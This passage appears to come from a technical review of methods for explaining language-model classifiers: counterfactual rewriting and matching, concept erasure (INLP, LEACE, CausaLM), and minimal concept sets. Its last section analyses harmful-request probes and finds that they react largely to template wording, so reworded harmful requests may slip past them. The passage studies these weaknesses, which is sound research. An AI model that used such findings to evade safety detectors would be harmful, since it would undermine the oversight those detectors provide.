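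### Rewriting by a language model against matching

In 2023, Gat and colleagues used the same reviews to test counterfactuals written by ChatGPT. They explained five sentiment models, including two versions of Llama 2, and averaged the error over 24 kinds of edit. With three examples in the prompt, ChatGPT's rewrites had an average error of 0.30. A much smaller model trained on human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. The error was 0.58 for the baseline from CEBaB and 0.66 when using a randomly chosen review with the right value for the edited concept.

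Rewriting is slow and expensive, so they also trained a network to find better matches. It learned to place a review close to its ChatGPT rewrites and far from rewrites that changed the wrong concept. Matching with this network lowered the error to 0.52 and was up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting.

Averaging over ten matches instead of using one reduced the error of every method, to 0.46 for the trained network and 0.54 for random matching. Ten random matches were therefore more accurate than a single match from the CEBaB baseline, which means that much of the error in matching comes from relying on one text.

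Gat and colleagues also proved that counterfactual methods rank the effects of concepts correctly on average, while any method that only analyses observed data can get the order wrong because of a hidden confounder. But the proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals lead to the right prediction on average, and rewrites with side effects may violate that assumption.

### LIBERTy: texts generated from a causal model

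Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, argue that a benchmark based on human edits mostly rewards methods that edit like humans. They built three datasets in which the causes are known because the researchers wrote the equations themselves:

- In interviews between nurses and a personnel department, the task is to predict whether the nurse will experience workplace violence. The equations are adapted from a study of nurses in Minnesota.
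- In posts to a medical forum, the task is to tell migraine, sinusitis and influenza apart. The disease causes the symptoms, and sensitivity to light and a blocked nose can also cause a headache.
- In personal statements by job applicants, the task is to rate the applicant. Gender, race and age influence education, which influences work experience, volunteering and certificates.

For example, the equation for an applicant's education is

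E = round(0.4 × (R + A + G) + ε), kept between 0 and 3

Here R, A and G are codes for race, age group and gender, and ε is random noise. For a white female applicant (R = 2, G = 0) in the middle age group (A = 1) with ε = 0, the formula gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. For a man (G = 1) with the same other values, it gives 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. To create the woman's counterfactual, the software keeps ε, changes the gender and recalculates everything that depends on gender, so she becomes a man with a master's degree.

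GPT-4o then writes both texts from the two lists of concept values. For both texts, it receives the same structural template and the same persona, with details such as the applicant's motivation and a family anecdote. The researchers set GPT-4o to choose the most probable token at every step so that chance doesn't add differences. The texts are about 310 to 350 words long, and each dataset has 932 to 1,317 test pairs.

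Toker and colleagues explained five models, all from 2024 or earlier. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and gave Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o only instructions.

Two scores measure how well an explanation predicts the actual effect. The error distance averages three differences between the predicted and actual changes in the class probabilities: the distance between the two lists of changes, the difference in their direction and the difference in their size. Suppose the probabilities of three classes change by (0.2, 0, −0.2), but the explanation predicts (0.4, 0, −0.4). The directions match, so that difference is 0. The other two are each 0.28, so the average is 0.19. The second score, order-faithfulness, is the share of comparisons in which the explanation correctly identifies which of two changes to the input raises a class's probability more.

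The table shows some of the results next to those Gat and colleagues obtained on CEBaB. The models and the number of matches differ, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Method | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy | Order-faithfulness on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model, no examples in the prompt | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
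| Matching on general similarity of sentences | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a network trained for the task | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The methods rank in almost the reverse order on LIBERTy compared with CEBaB. Rewriting dropped from best to worst, while matching with a network trained for the task rose from worst to best.

How well the trained network works depends partly on which model it explains. The network is a DeBERTa model that learned the same task as the DeBERTa model under test. Its error was 0.16 for that model but 0.48 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o when matching on the predicted probabilities of all concepts. Its advantage may therefore be small for models that differ from it.

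Toker and colleagues also tested whether methods could rank concepts by their overall importance. ConceptSHAP, which they ran on concept activation vectors from TCAV, ordered between 33% and 45% of concept pairs correctly, depending on the dataset. Guessing would get about half right. The best of the matching methods ordered 78% to 88% correctly.

### Do proprietary models react less to demographic concepts?

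Toker and colleagues measured each model's sensitivity to a concept by summing the absolute changes in its class probabilities and averaging the sums over the test pairs. They conclude that proprietary language models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of training meant to reduce bias. In this selection of their results, the last column is the concept's effect on the correct label, according to the equations.

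| Concept | DeBERTa | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Effect on the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicants: gender | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Job applicants: race | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Job applicants: education | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Job applicants: certificates | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Nurses: race | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
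| Nurses: gender | 1.19 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Nurses: department | 0.60 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.23 |

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the study, and it reacted more strongly to the nurses' race than any other model. Llama-3.1, whose weights are public, reacted less than GPT-4o to every demographic concept in the nurse interviews. But it reacted just as weakly to the department, so it seems to have been generally unresponsive to the task.

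The three more sensitive models had also learned from data in which demographic concepts predict the label, whereas Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o had not. That alone could explain much of the difference in sensitivity. A better test would compare one model before and after training on such data, using the same instructions.

For job applicants, the measure doesn't separate direct from total effects either. In the equations, gender influences an applicant's quality only through education and what follows from it. A model that ignored gender would still react to a counterfactual that changes it, because the applicant's degree may change too. GPT-4o's sensitivity to education is half of education's effect on the correct label, and its sensitivity to gender is a little over half of gender's effect. Its weak reaction to gender might therefore only reflect its weak reaction to education.

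Toker and colleagues explicitly instructed GPT-4o to use demographic information when rating applicants, yet the effect of gender on its ratings was still the weakest in the table, which favours their interpretation. Changing only the stated gender and keeping the degree the same would test whether gender affects the ratings.

### Can a language model supply the ground truth?

Gat and colleagues had already used model-written counterfactuals as the standard. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite tweets as if people of a different age, gender or job had written them, and treated the results as correct. ChatGPT's rewrites came closest to this standard, with an average error of 0.39 compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. But both models come from the same company, so the agreement could reflect similarities in how they edit. Gat and colleagues themselves note that the standard was also model-generated.

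Toker and colleagues answer this objection by making GPT-4o part of the causal model. GPT-4o writes both texts in the same way from known concept values, so its text for the new values is the counterfactual by definition, not a guess about how an existing text would change. They still call the result "silver" rather than "gold" because the texts are synthetic. They also argue that the causal model's equations needn't describe the real world, because an explanation only has to be faithful to the model it explains.

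The second argument is sound. A change in a model's output between two texts is a fact about the model, even if the texts describe a world that doesn't exist. But it doesn't follow that the named concept caused the change. In one LIBERTy pair, an applicant's socioeconomic status rises from low to medium, and the new statement also adds a mention of opportunities to lead teams. A screening model might react to the leadership and not to the applicant's background. LIBERTy would count that reaction as an effect of socioeconomic status, because GPT-4o added the leadership in response to the change in status. The benchmark therefore measures the effect of giving GPT-4o a different concept value, which may differ from the effect of the concept as people would express it.

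Human checks suggest that such differences are usually modest. Thirteen annotators gave an average rating of 4.44 out of 5 for how plausible the second text was as a genuine counterfactual of the first. They could find or infer 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the personal statements. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive concepts when it writes. If it leaves out an applicant's race, race can't affect a screening model's output.

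Small changes in wording can also inflate the sensitivity scores. The scores add up absolute changes, so increases and decreases caused by wording don't cancel, and even a concept with no effect would usually score above zero. Generating pairs with the same concept values but slightly different instructions would show how large this baseline is.

The reason rewriting did so badly on LIBERTy is less clear. Toker and colleagues used Gemini-1.5-Pro for the rewriting and argue that it had to guess how the other concepts would change. But telling it which concepts depended on the edited one only lowered the error from 0.59 to 0.57 in a test with personal statements. Rewriting also did worst on the medical posts, where most symptoms cause no other symptom and the model has little to guess. Matching has an advantage because its candidates come from the same GPT-4o process as the correct answers.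 Adding counterfactuals that people wrote from the same concept values would help show how much this advantage matters.

Researchers also disagree about what a counterfactual means when a language model samples its words at random. Toker and colleagues avoid the issue by removing the randomness, but suggest generating several counterfactuals and averaging their effects as an alternative. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues for treating the randomness as a real part of the model. On this view, a changed prompt has a range of possible outputs rather than a single text that the model "would have" written.

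Finally, results on synthetic texts may not carry over to natural ones. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) uses generated counterfactuals to find which concepts influence a language model's classifications and how those concepts influence each other. Different models relied on similar concepts on structured synthetic tasks, but each used its own shortcuts on more natural data. An explanation method that works for several models on LIBERTy could therefore fail for some of them on real job applications.

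## What happens when a concept is removed from the network's representation?

Rewriting a text to change one concept can change others too, as when GPT-4o fixed typos without being asked. Researchers can instead leave the text unchanged and delete the concept from the activations partway through the network. If the output changes, the model presumably used the deleted information. This method requires labelled examples and access to the activations, but no written counterfactuals.

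### Subtracting a direction

Let w be a vector of length 1 in the direction that predicts the concept. The product h · w is how far an activation h extends in that direction, and subtracting that part gives

h′ = h − (h · w) w

Every activation now has h′ · w = 0, so a probe that relies only on w gives the same answer for all inputs. A different probe may still detect the concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, therefore trains a new probe on the projected activations, subtracts its direction too, and repeats these steps until a linear probe is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

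INLP can remove too much. In the earlier example of two activation numbers with correlated noise, the best probe pointed along (1, −0.9) although the concept affected only the first number. If the concept is "plural", the first number might average 0.5 for plural subjects and −0.5 for singular ones, while the second averages 0 for both and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the probe's direction then still leaves a small difference between plural and singular, so a second round of INLP removes the only direction left.

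Two quicker methods are mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes the direction between the two averages, which here deletes the first number. LEACE, a closed-form method, removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible. Here it replaces the first number with 0.9 times the second, the best guess of the first number from what remains.

| Method | The activation (2, 1) becomes | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
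|---|---|---|
| No removal | (2, 1) | 87% |
| INLP, one round | (1.39, 1.55) | 60% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% |
| Mean projection | (0, 1) | 50% |
| LEACE | (0.9, 1) | 50% |

INLP has also destroyed the second number, which had nothing to do with plurality. If the model relied on that number for something else, its output would change for a reason unrelated to plurality.

### Amnesic probing

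Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs for predicting words. They removed one property at a time from the last layer and then let the model finish its prediction. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%. The last column of the table gives its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

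| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% | 13% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
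| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundary information from the representation did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't show how much a model uses a property, and they found almost no correlation between the two across the six properties.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe accuracies have different baselines. For named entities, always guessing the most common label is already right 86% of the time. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats this baseline, the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy is 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But six properties are too few to establish whether the two are correlated. The phrase boundaries remain a good counterexample for the last layer. When BERT predicted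 hidden words, removing the boundaries from some middle layers reduced its accuracy, so it may have finished using them before the last layer.

The effect of a removal also varied greatly between types of word. Removing the 12 parts of speech from BERT's representation cut its accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on hidden nouns only from 43% to 34%. After the removal, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another.

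### The concept or the damage?

Deleting hundreds of directions would harm almost any network, so it matters to compare the results with removing random directions. For grammatical relations with hidden words, INLP removed 820 directions, although BERT's activations have only 768 numbers. Removing random directions lowered word accuracy to 4.7%, the same as INLP, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information.

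As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct label for each word and retrained the end of the network. If the removal had deleted only the label, accuracy should have recovered. In the main experiment, accuracy rose to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have deleted other information as well.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. In the paper's replication with INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the concept in two of the three cases. Mean projection and LEACE needed to remove only 12 to 45 directions, and with them removing the concept always did more damage than removing random directions.

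The estimated effects were also much smaller in the replication. Removing the 12 parts of speech had lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points in the original study, but in the replication it lowered accuracy by 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. The order of the three properties changed too. Grammatical relations had seemed the most important, but with either of the newer methods the 45 parts of speech ranked first.

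With so few directions, however, the random control is easy to pass. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) found that in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output in a typical context was sensitive mainly to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, around 1% of those available. If BERT is similar, 12 random directions out of 768 will mostly miss the ones that affect its output. Removing an unrelated concept that accounts for as much of the variation in the activations as the concept being tested would be a harder test.

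Shafran and Geva added concept directions instead of removing them, but their results also matter for averaging the effects of removal. Across 50 concepts, the effect of adding a direction depended strongly on the context. It was 95% smaller where the words associated with the concept were unlikely to appear anyway, and in some contexts adding the direction suppressed the concept. The average effect can therefore be small even when the effect in particular contexts is large.

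### Forgetting one concept and keeping another

Removing a concept can also remove information that correlates with it. Suppose a classifier judges the sentiment of political articles, and critical adjectives are especially common in articles about one politician. Deleting the direction that represents those adjectives from the activations may also delete some of the information about the politician.

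Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, address this by training a second copy of BERT to forget one concept and retain another. The copy minimises

L = L_BERT + L_keep − λ L_forget

The first term is the error on BERT's usual training tasks, and the second is the error in predicting the concept to keep, such as the politician. The last is the error in predicting the concept to forget, such as whether a hidden word is an adjective. Because of the minus sign, training changes the copy to increase this last error, while a small classifier is trained to reduce it. The number λ sets how much forgetting counts. The researchers then train one classifier on the original BERT and one on the copy, and compare their outputs.

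They tested this on artificial sentences about moods, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", for which the true counterfactual is easy to write. They swapped the names and pronouns to measure the actual effect of gender or race on the classifier. The table shows the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities.

| Concept | Correlation with mood in training | Actual effect | CausaLM | INLP |
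|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were close to the true effect in all four cases, while INLP overestimated the effect of race by a factor of 42 in a case where race had almost no effect. Feder and colleagues suspect that INLP deleted other concepts along with race. But they also used INLP's default classifier for its estimates, which alone could change the probabilities.

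CausaLM has a similar weakness, since it compares two separately trained models. It estimates how a classifier would behave if its encoder had never represented the concept, which isn't quite the same as showing whether the existing classifier uses the concept. Two training runs also rarely produce identical probabilities, so the estimate, like LIBERTy's sensitivity scores, will usually be above zero even for a concept with no effect. On CEBaB's real restaurant reviews, CausaLM did worse than the simple baseline, as we saw in the previous section.

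### What linear removal leaves behind

A concept can remain in a network's activations in a form that no linear method detects. Suppose plural subjects produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and singular subjects produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so mean projection and LEACE leave the activations unchanged. But a later layer can take the absolute value of the sum of the two numbers, which is 2 for every plural subject and 0 for every singular one. If the output stays the same after a linear removal, the model may still be using the concept.

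After Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers may have rebuilt the information from non-linear traces, or from the special tokens that the researchers had left untouched.

Several groups have since developed non-linear methods for removing concepts. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a concept became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) also examines the trade-off between removing more of a concept and keeping useful information. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier methods offered either "provable but incomplete linear erasure" or stronger erasure without guarantees. The paper presents a non-linear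 method with a proof, but the proof depends on conditions that a trained system may not meet exactly.

Earlier critics had shown that a model could learn, with further training, to use the traces left after a concept is removed. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that these traces matter less for explaining a model than for, say, hiding a person's gender. To explain an existing model, we need to know only whether it already uses them. The distinction is fair, but a null result is still inconclusive, because the existing model may well use the traces.

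Probe results also need careful interpretation. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) applied a filter that shrank parts of the activations in three language models. Newly trained probes still had 89% accuracy, because a new probe can compensate by using larger weights. Two other removal methods, LEACE and INLP, did lower probe accuracy. However, the models generated no text after the removal, so the experiment is evidence about what linear probes can detect, not about what the models use.

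### Swapping one value for another

After a removal, the network represents the subject of a sentence as neither singular nor plural, which rarely happens with ordinary sentences. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive for natural inputs but become active after such an edit. In the example with the correlated numbers, a later unit might compute ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 2). Because the two numbers rise and fall together, the result is nearly always 0, as it is for (2.3, 2.5). Deleting the first number gives (0, 2.5), which raises the unit's value to 0.5. The output could then change because of a unit that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. LEACE would give (2.25, 2.5) and leave the unit off. Some departures from natural activations are harmless, but a random control doesn't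 show which ones.

Replacing a concept's value is one way to stay closer to natural activations. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, split each activation into a part x∥ that contains the linear information about the concept and a remainder x⊥. They keep the remainder and predict the other part from it, using only texts with the desired value z:

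new x∥ = W(z) x⊥ + b(z)

W(z) and b(z) come from an ordinary linear regression. In the activation (2, 1), the second number is the remainder. Among plural subjects, the best prediction for the first number is 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.4, so the plural version is (1.4, 1). The singular version is (0.4, 1), and LEACE's result, (0.9, 1), is halfway between them.

Lemberger and Saillenfest compared the predicted effects with those of real edits to CEBaB's restaurant reviews. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.83 stars with real edits and 2.15 with edited activations. For service, the figures were 1.36 and 2.02. The method ranked the four aspects correctly but exaggerated the effect of service by almost half, perhaps because good service and good food tend to occur together. It predicted the size of individual effects better than the CEBaB baseline did, but was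 slightly worse at predicting their direction.

The method did much worse on artificial sentences about moods when the training data contained no correlation between gender and mood. Editing the gender in the sentences changed the class probabilities by 0.159 on average, but the method predicted a change of only 0.013. It may have missed non-linear information about gender. However, the edits also introduced different names, and the classifier may have reacted to those instead of to gender.

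To compare removal with swapping, Canby and colleagues used sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", in which BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". Only the number of the subject, "boy", should matter. They trained separate probes to check each edit for two properties. Completeness, C, is how fully the edit changed the number of "boy", and selectivity, S, is how well it preserved the number of "keys". Reliability combines them:

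R = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. Swapping was more complete and more reliable than removal in every layer, but no method was reliable in all of them. These scores depend on probes, which may overlook information that BERT can use.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same test to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They edited the representation by following the gradient that makes "are" more likely and "is" less likely, instead of training a probe to find a direction. By Canby and colleagues' measure, this was more reliable than earlier methods. However, it is close to circular as a test of reliance, because a direction chosen to make the model write "are" will do so whether or not the model normally chooses "are" by representing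 the subject as plural.

### Smallest sets of concepts

Redundant concepts cause the same problem as redundant words like "happy and excited". For example, a classifier might answer "ship" if it detects either a boat or both a harbour and the sea. If a photograph contains all three, deleting any one of these concepts from the network's representation doesn't change the answer.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore search for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that is enough to keep the answer when all other concepts are removed. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the answer. Neither may contain a superfluous concept. For the imagined photograph, the abductive explanations are {boat} and {harbour, sea}, and the contrastive ones are {boat, harbour}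 and {boat, sea}.

With 300 concepts, checking whether "boat" is enough to produce the network's original answer would mean testing it with every combination of the other 299. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring a deleted concept never changes the original answer. If "boat" is enough on its own, it is then also enough with any other concepts present, so they only need to run the network once, with all the others deleted. They present experimental support for the assumption, but it could fail for a concept that counts against a class.

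They tested image classifiers with 150 to 300 concepts, using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to turn each concept's name into a direction. In most cases, such as all correctly recognised cars, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image, although a single image could have hundreds. Explanations with one or two concepts generally applied to more images than longer ones. Some explanations were odd. For example, when CLIP itself was the classifier, one of the most common explanations for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". CLIP may use something sausage-like to recognise ships, or the direction for "sausage" may also respond to long, rounded hulls.

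The results also depended heavily on the removal method. For correctly recognised cars, the same network and search procedure gave an average of 1,602 contrastive explanations per image with a new projection method, 167 with LEACE and 56 with SPLiCE. SPLiCE rebuilds each activation from a few concepts. The researchers had to drop it for another type of network because the rebuilding often changed the network's answer before they had deleted anything.

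Unnatural activations are especially a problem for abductive explanations. To show that "harbour" is enough for the network to answer "ship", the method deletes every other concept in the vocabulary at once, and probably no photograph would produce the activation that remains.

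## How can a response to meaning be told from a response to wording?

A direction labelled "harmful request" may partly represent a phrase its examples share, such as "How to make a", just as the direction for "CEO" may have reflected suits and ties. To separate meaning from wording, researchers have to change one while keeping the other the same.

### Two meanings in two wordings

The simplest way to do this is a crossed design, in which each of two meanings appears in each of two wordings. Let y(m, w) be the average output for one combination, where m is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and w is 1 for the original template and 0 for a rewording. Then

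effect of meaning = ½ {[y(1,1) − y(0,1)] + [y(1,0) − y(0,0)]}

effect of wording = ½ {[y(1,1) − y(1,0)] + [y(0,1) − y(0,0)]}

interaction = [y(1,1) − y(0,1)] − [y(1,0) − y(0,0)]

The effect of meaning is a causal concept effect averaged over the two wordings. The interaction is how much more the meaning matters in the template than in the rewording, and it is calculated in the same way as for "not smart". The table shows the percentage of requests that four imaginary detectors would flag.

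| Detector responds to | Harmful, template | Harmless, template | Harmful, reworded | Harmless, reworded | Meaning | Wording | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The template | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Harm, but only in the template | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Harm or the template | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | −100 |

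An ordinary test set often contains only harmful requests in their typical wording and harmless requests in other wording, so all four detectors would get a perfect score on it. The last two also have the same effects of meaning and wording, and only the interaction distinguishes them. One misses harmful requests in other wording, while the other raises false alarms over harmless requests in the wording typical of harmful ones. The same design works for programs, with what the code does in place of the meaning.

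### Probes for malicious requests

Wang and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones, using the last layer's activation for the last token. The harmful requests came from public collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench. In the results below, the ordinary ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. GPT-4o then replaced the content of the harmful requests but kept the grammar, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread", and afterwards reworded these harmless versions. The table shows how many requests the probes flagged as harmful, with the differences in percentage points.

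| Model | Source | Harmful, template | Harmless, template | Harmless, reworded | Change from meaning | Change from wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% | 23.4 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% | 23.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% | 20.1 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% | 20.3 | 77.0 |
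| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% | 25.9 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% | 36.0 | 63.5 |

(The figures for harmful requests seem to be accuracies on a mix of harmful and ordinary requests, so the share of harmful ones flagged may differ by a few points.)

In every row, rewording a harmless request changed the result more than removing the harm from a request in the template did. This is strong evidence that the probes relied heavily on wording. But Wang and colleagues didn't measure the fourth cell, harmful requests in new wording, and the overall comparison depends on it. Subtracting the formulas gives

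effect of meaning − effect of wording = y(1,0) − y(0,1)

Meaning matters more than wording overall if the probe flags reworded harmful requests more often than harmless requests in the template. For Gemma on AdvBench, the probe flags 75.6% of harmless requests in the template, but the rate for reworded harmful requests is missing. If that rate were 99%, the effect of meaning would be about 53 percentage points and that of wording about 29. If it were 40.7%, the effects would be 23.4 and 58.3 points, with no interaction between meaning and wording.

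Tests on new datasets suggest that the missing figure could be low. A probe on Gemma-3-4B trained on a different collection of harmful requests was 99.6% accurate on that collection, but recognised only 34.2% of the requests in AdvBench. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, trained on yet another collection, recognised just 0.4%. However, the collections may also differ in topic, so these results can't supply the missing figure.

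Replacing "bomb" with "bread" also removes an alarming word, so Wang and colleagues tested the probes on harmless prompts from XSTest that use such words innocently, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. Some of the 23.4 points may therefore be a response to words like "bomb" in any context. The rewriting may also have added odd wording, since GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that resemble the original in sound or form. One example in the instructions changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes".

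### What word counts can do

Wang and colleagues compared their probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which only use how often words and short phrases occur in each class. The classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on test data from the same collections, mostly above 95%. A high score on these collections therefore can't distinguish a detector of harm from a list of keywords, though the comparison doesn't prove that the probes used the same words as the classifiers.

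A study of the open OLMo models, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, provides an even simpler baseline: the same models near the start of training. It measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes already scored about 0.9 at that stage, when the models had learned very little. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so a probe can identify harmful requests from a few words that are more common in them.

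*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 paper, reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models, and concludes that the probes relied on surface cues. The probes clearly depended on the removed words, but losing those words alone should have lowered AUROC only to about 0.5, the level of chance. A score below 0.10 means that a probe ranked the harmless prompt above the harmful one in more than nine out of ten pairs, so something left in the edited prompts must have separated the classes in the wrong direction.

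### Did the probe fail, or the model?

A model may have a concept of harm even if a probe trained to detect it reacts to wording instead. Training a probe finds whatever best separates the examples. If a common phrase does that, training can produce a probe that detects the phrase and doesn't use the network's direction for harm.

Wang and colleagues asked the three models whether requests were harmful, and the models recognised 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful ones and at least 99.8% of the ordinary ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this knowledge. But these were the original requests, which word counts can also classify well, so this test has the same weakness as the first test of the probes. Asking the models about the harmless requests in the harmful template would have been much more informative.

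Better evidence comes from training a probe on data where keywords are a poor guide. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used all 450 XSTest prompts, which include harmful counterparts such as "How can I kill a person?". He trained probes on four language models that had not yet been trained for chat, and tested the probes on types of prompt left out of their training data. The probes' AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text. The activations therefore contained information about harm that this text classifier missed.

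The probes' advantage shrank on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where they scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Some of these false alarms may be debatable, because the labels came from the benchmark's moderation process. Still, the probes were probably detecting, in part, whether a prompt sounds harmful.

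The result can also depend on when researchers record the activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each request and trained the probe on the activation at the end of that instruction. They used 13 datasets and always tested the probe on one it had not seen. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with adding no instruction.

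| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |

The unexplained labels "A" and "B" helped the probes for Llama and Gemma almost as much as the real categories did. (Qwen's probes had little room to improve.) The request to classify apparently mattered more than any mention of malice, although naming the real categories did help when the detector was allowed very few false alarms. In Gemma, adding a suffix also raised the AUROC of probes tested on unfamiliar sources from 0.74 to 0.93. Nobody had retrained the model, so it must have been able to make the distinction even when the score was lower. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect actual harmfulness.

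### Harm and refusal at different tokens

A model could also distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and still answer some harmful requests or refuse some harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) investigates this possibility by examining both kinds of error in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

In a chat prompt, a few template tokens follow the user's request and mark the start of the model's reply. At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for harmful requests it refused than to those for harmless requests it answered. At the last token of the whole prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model refused, so those for harmful requests it answered were closer to those for harmless requests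 it answered.

Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation. By the end of the prompt, the model may simply have misjudged the harm in these cases, and the activations might still be grouped by the model's judgment of harm. They therefore took a direction from each position and tested what adding it to the activations did. In ordinary use, both directions made the models refuse harmless requests, so they needed a question for which judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to different answers. They asked whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The results followed this pattern:

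| Request | Without changes | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

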